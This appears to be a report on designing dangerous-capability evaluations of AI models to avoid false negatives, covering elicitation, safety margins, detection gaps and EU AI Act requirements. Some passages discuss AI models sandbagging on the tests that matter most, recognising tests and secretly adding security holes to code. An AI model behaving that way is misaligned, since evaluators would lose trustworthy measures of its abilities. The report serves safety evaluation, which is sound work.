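| Interface | Text commands or the agent's own code can replace clicking | The attack has to happen in real time, or needs tools the attacker can't get |
| Laboratory skill | The attacker has trained staff or can hire them | The attacker is a novice working alone |
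| Coordination | One agent can do the whole job, or a person can organise several | The concern is that many copies could work together without human direction |

The rule gives no clear answer when the effort or money needed to remove a demand is unknown or falling. For hacking tools, it fell as soon as researchers published the Incalmo toolkit. Laboratory help is also a matter of degree, because a novice might be able to pay someone to do one step but not the whole procedure. Some aids, such as a notebook that suggests what to try next, remove an incidental demand but also supply part of the target ability.

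In these cases evaluators can run the test with and without the demand and state which kind of attacker each score represents. If both scores lead to the same decision, evaluators don't have to settle which is more realistic. If they lead to different decisions, the score without the demand deserves more weight for a model that people can download, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies they already have.

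### Design steps

Evaluators should first write down the threat model, list everything the task demands and decide which demands to keep. They should also choose the score that would count as dangerous before they see any results. The remaining steps are:

1. **Test component skills as well as the whole task.** A low score on the whole task is most convincing if the model also fails an essential component on its own. If it passes every component and fails only when they are combined, a better scaffold may be all it needs.
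2. **Give credit for milestones.** These show where attempts stop, and they can rise before any attempt succeeds.
3. **Supply notes and working tools.** Running a known solution through the tools first will show whether the task is possible with them.
4. **Use more than one answer format.** An answer that a person would understand should not fail because a program cannot read it.
5. **Raise the budget until scores level off.** If that is too expensive, the score applies only to attackers with the same budget.
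6. **Include harmless control tasks.** These should make the same demands without requiring the target ability.
7. **Make enough attempts.** With no successes in 10 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With none in 60, the limit is about 5%.
8. **Report curves and causes of failure.** Readers need the score at each budget and a count of why attempts failed, including refusals.

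### A test redesigned from start to finish

A harmless test of fault-finding, with invented results, shows how these steps work together. A simulated museum keeps its records in 20 linked databases, and an exhibit label shows the wrong date because one database contains a faulty rule. An agent has to trace the error, repair the rule and report its code. The evaluators want to know whether a volunteer with $100 and some programming experience could fix the fault with a model's help. The museum has lost its diagram of how the databases connect, so neither the agent nor the volunteer can use it.

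In the original test, the agent clicks through screens, has a budget of one million tokens and cannot keep notes. It must put the code alone on the last line of its reply. Models A and B each succeed in 2 of 40 attempts. The evaluators then run a control task with the same screens and a similar number of steps, but tell the agent at the start which rule is faulty. Even then, each model succeeds in only 4 of 40 attempts, so the original scores are almost no evidence of how well either model can find faults.

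Next, the evaluators read the transcripts of Model A's 38 failures. The model ran out of tokens in 18 and repeated finished work in 9. In 6 it repaired the right rule but reported the code in the wrong format, and in 5 it blamed the wrong rule. A volunteer could pay for more tokens, give the agent a file for notes, read a badly formatted answer and let the agent use text commands instead of clicking. The evaluators make all four changes but still leave out the diagram, because the volunteer has no way to get it.

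| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Same attempts, any clear answer accepted | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| With notes and text commands, 1 million tokens | 16 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| The same with 5 million tokens | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| The same with 10 million tokens | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Control task with the final settings | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

Model A's original score of 5% was a false negative. Its score rose to 60% and then stopped rising between 5 and 10 million tokens. Model B's score hardly changed, even though the model could now complete the control task almost every time.

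The milestones show that Model B opened the database containing the faulty rule in 31 of its 40 final attempts but identified the rule in only 3. The evaluators then test identification alone by showing each model 20 rules from one database and asking which is faulty. Model A is right in 26 of 40 trials and Model B in 4, where guessing would give about 2. Model B's low score is now good evidence that it cannot reliably recognise this kind of fault.

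The evaluators also check that they haven't made the test too easy. A much weaker model with the same notes and commands never succeeds, so these aids alone are not enough to find the fault. When the evaluators supply the missing diagram, Model A succeeds in 34 of 40 attempts. They report this 85% success rate separately because it applies to a staff member who kept a copy of the diagram, not to the volunteer.

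Model B succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, or 7.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%. The attempts also involved only one fault, and a real test would need many.

### When a low score puts an upper limit on risk

Even a careful test measures a model only under test conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what else must be true before evaluators can treat the result as an upper limit on what the model will do in use. They have to choose a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model secretly adds to a company's code each month. They then build a similar task, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate from the task to the harm.

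A test score can be too low because real attackers get more out of the model than the testers did. To rule this out, the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. The team can also adopt better scaffolds as researchers publish them. But no such team can match everyone who might improve a model once it is available to download.

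A result can also be too low because the model performs worse in the test than in use, for example by sandbagging. The simpler of two solutions Redwood Research considers is to prompt a helpful-only model, on the theory that training it to be helpful has already removed most habits that lower its scores. This works for a general reluctance to do harmful tasks if the training included some harmful tasks. It may not work for a model that sandbags only on the few tests that matter most.

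The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. Training should correct underperformance if the model also underperforms during training, but that is hard to guarantee with a small collection of tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, and one of the other five tests whether models can secretly cooperate. If a model sandbags only on that task, training would not correct it, and the model would still fail the task in the test.

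Training on human examples has another weakness, because the best method for a model may not be the one a person would use. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so teaching them to imitate the experts could have made them worse at the tasks.

Redwood Research judged that the models of its time could not sandbag in such a targeted way, so prompting a helpful-only model was enough. That judgement needs fresh evidence for each new generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

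### Safety margins and retesting

Since elicitation is never perfect, developers should act at a score below the one they consider dangerous. The gap between these two scores is a *safety margin*. It should cover sampling error, abilities that the testers failed to elicit, and improvements that users could make before the next test.

Suppose the museum's evaluators consider a success rate of 50% dangerous. Better scaffolds have recently added up to 15 points between one test and the next. Adding 15 points to Model B's upper limit of 20% gives 35%, well below the threshold. A third model that succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts would score only 25%, but its upper limit is about 41%, and adding 15 points gives 56%. The evaluators should treat that model as having crossed the threshold. Adding the two allowances is crude and probably too cautious, since both are unlikely to reach their maximum together,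 but it lets others challenge the size of the margin.

Past gains from better elicitation can help evaluators decide how much margin to leave for further gains. According to the UK AI Security Institute, research suggests that good elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A developer that has tried only a few prompts therefore needs a much larger margin than one that has tried many tools and scaffolds and trained the model on the task.

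A margin is also adequate only for a limited time. Redwood Research recommends testing for current conditions and repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. As long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can respond if the new score is too high. For a model that anyone can download, the margin has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they use it, and nobody knows how to estimate that with confidence.

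### How gaps in testing delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others. They place AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. Each part of the scale has a detection rate r. If a threshold lies below a system's true level, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is:

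P(miss) = exp(−sum of r × width, over each part of the scale between the threshold and the true level)

They compare strong and weak sets of tests, with a threshold at level 5. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce their results. The table shows the chance, calculated from those rates, that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when systems reach level 10.

| Coverage | Strong tests | Weak tests |
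|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every level | less than 0.01% | 8% |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

With even coverage, the strong tests detect the crossing about half a level late on average, and the weak tests about one and a half levels late. The estimates also stay too low, by about half a level with the strong tests and two levels with the weak ones. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, even the strong tests can have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

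Task demands could produce both kinds of weakness. If a demand cut the weak tests' rate from 0.5 to 0.25 at every level, the chance of missing the crossing would rise from 8% to 29%. Many demands also have their largest effect at the top of the scale, because the most dangerous tasks tend to be the longest and are the first to exhaust a fixed token budget. A set of tests can therefore track progress well for years and then become unreliable just as systems approach the threshold.

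If evaluators put all their tests above the threshold, they would not see the danger rising and might have no safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests of severe dangers and tests close to what current systems can do. They also warn that competition leaves companies little time to build new tests.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain why it would be hard to estimate the rates of real tests. The formula treats detection at different levels as independent, so if the tests share an awkward format, the chance of missing a crossing will be higher than the formula gives. The model also assumes no false positives, so it cannot be used to measure what is lost by making tests too easy.

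Bova and colleagues also list motivated reasoning as a danger. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss a warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. The threat-model rule can be abused in the same way, because a company that dislikes a high score can always think of an extra difficulty that an attacker might have faced. This is a good reason to record, before anyone runs a test, which demands it will keep.

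### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

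Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, comes close to the threat-model rule. Signatories must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the relevant attackers, and must test it with tools and scaffolds that at least match those people are expected to use with it. They must also use methods that are at least state of the art to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging.

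Several other duties bear directly on false negatives:

- Evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially.
- They also need enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- The safety margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.
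- Developers must tell the AI Office how they elicited the model, why they consider the risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.
- They must update their report if new tools, further training or larger budgets materially change what the model can do. For their most capable models, they generally have to send an update at least every six months.

Developers must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can miss a hidden fault. If a formatting problem affected 20% of attempts, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five contained it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it might first need a reason to suspect a problem.

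The code also lets a developer skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If a demand in those benchmarks hides the new model's improvement, the low score could let the developer skip the more thorough tests that would have revealed it. The code reduces this risk by requiring a wide margin for measurement errors, and by ruling out the exemption if the developer has other reasons to think the danger has grown.

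GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* objects that developers still have considerable freedom in how they test and report biological risks. Companies use different methods, human baselines and report formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare them. GovAI also finds that companies have less consistently considered trusted-access programmes, which can change the threat model because their users may get a version with fewer safeguards.

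Monitoring after release could reveal some abilities that the tests missed. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysis of how people use a model can feed into its risk assessment. Monitoring helps only if someone notices a dangerous use in time, so it cannot replace a good test before release.

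### What companies disclose

In 2025, before the enforcement powers took effect, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticised the safety reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, many of which gave test results without explaining why these meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its high-risk threshold but had not crossed it, and did not explain what result would have changed its mind.

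Stein-Perlman also gave examples of poor elicitation, and acknowledged choosing striking ones because the public information was too limited for a systematic study:

| Test | Company's first score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, with better elicitation by other researchers |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | about 0.15 | about 0.72, after the company allowed several attempts |
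| Anthropic, AI research (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51, from METR's earlier test |

The Meta model turned out not to be dangerous, so the conclusion was right even though the test did not support it. On the last comparison, Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that weaker elicitation caused the difference and said Anthropic should have explained it.

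One reader defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that current tests make few demands on long-term memory or continuous learning, so high scores exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice. People make the same objection to removing task demands. The argument may justify a high threshold for a particular test, but a company that relies on it should say so and check whether an attacker could supply the missing memory.

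Companies also differed in how much they disclosed about their elicitation methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had published about one model each. Anthropic described flexible token limits, automatic summaries, tools, helpful-only versions and prompts revised after studying failures. Google DeepMind described scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts (10 to 50 on hacking tests). OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions and custom training, but did not say on which tests. The comparison lists no disclosed methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders had no basis for trusting a low score from them.

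Anthropic's 2026 system cards address part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. The card for Mythos 5.1, for example, gave the pass mark for the DNA screening test and acknowledged the weaknesses of the grader and the helpful-only version. It also reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's assessment. Despite these disclosures, the limited budget in the RNA test left open the possibility of a false negative.

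Anthropic also took Mythos 5.1's on-trend result on a general capability index as a sign that the model was not a much greater advance than earlier models. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic has largely acted responsibly in making such judgements, but considers them a poor basis for regulation because a less careful company could use them to justify going ahead. Such an index could also stay on trend while one dangerous ability rose sharply.

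Anthropic's current policy is less specific about elicitation than the European code. It requires a risk report every three to six months, with threat models, evaluation results and the company's reasoning, but it does not list elicitation methods among the required contents. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The role of thresholds has changed too. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. A low score is now one part of a published argument, so the quality of that argument matters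 more.

Companies have started to explain how they meet the European standard. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI did so in July 2026. Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which offers sample wording that is based mainly on the code and that anyone may copy.

Outside reviewers can test whether a company's argument holds up, but access to the model is not enough, as Brookings notes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). They also need time, the full transcripts and permission to change the scaffold. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only when a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. The company is working towards regular reviews of other reports.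 According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.
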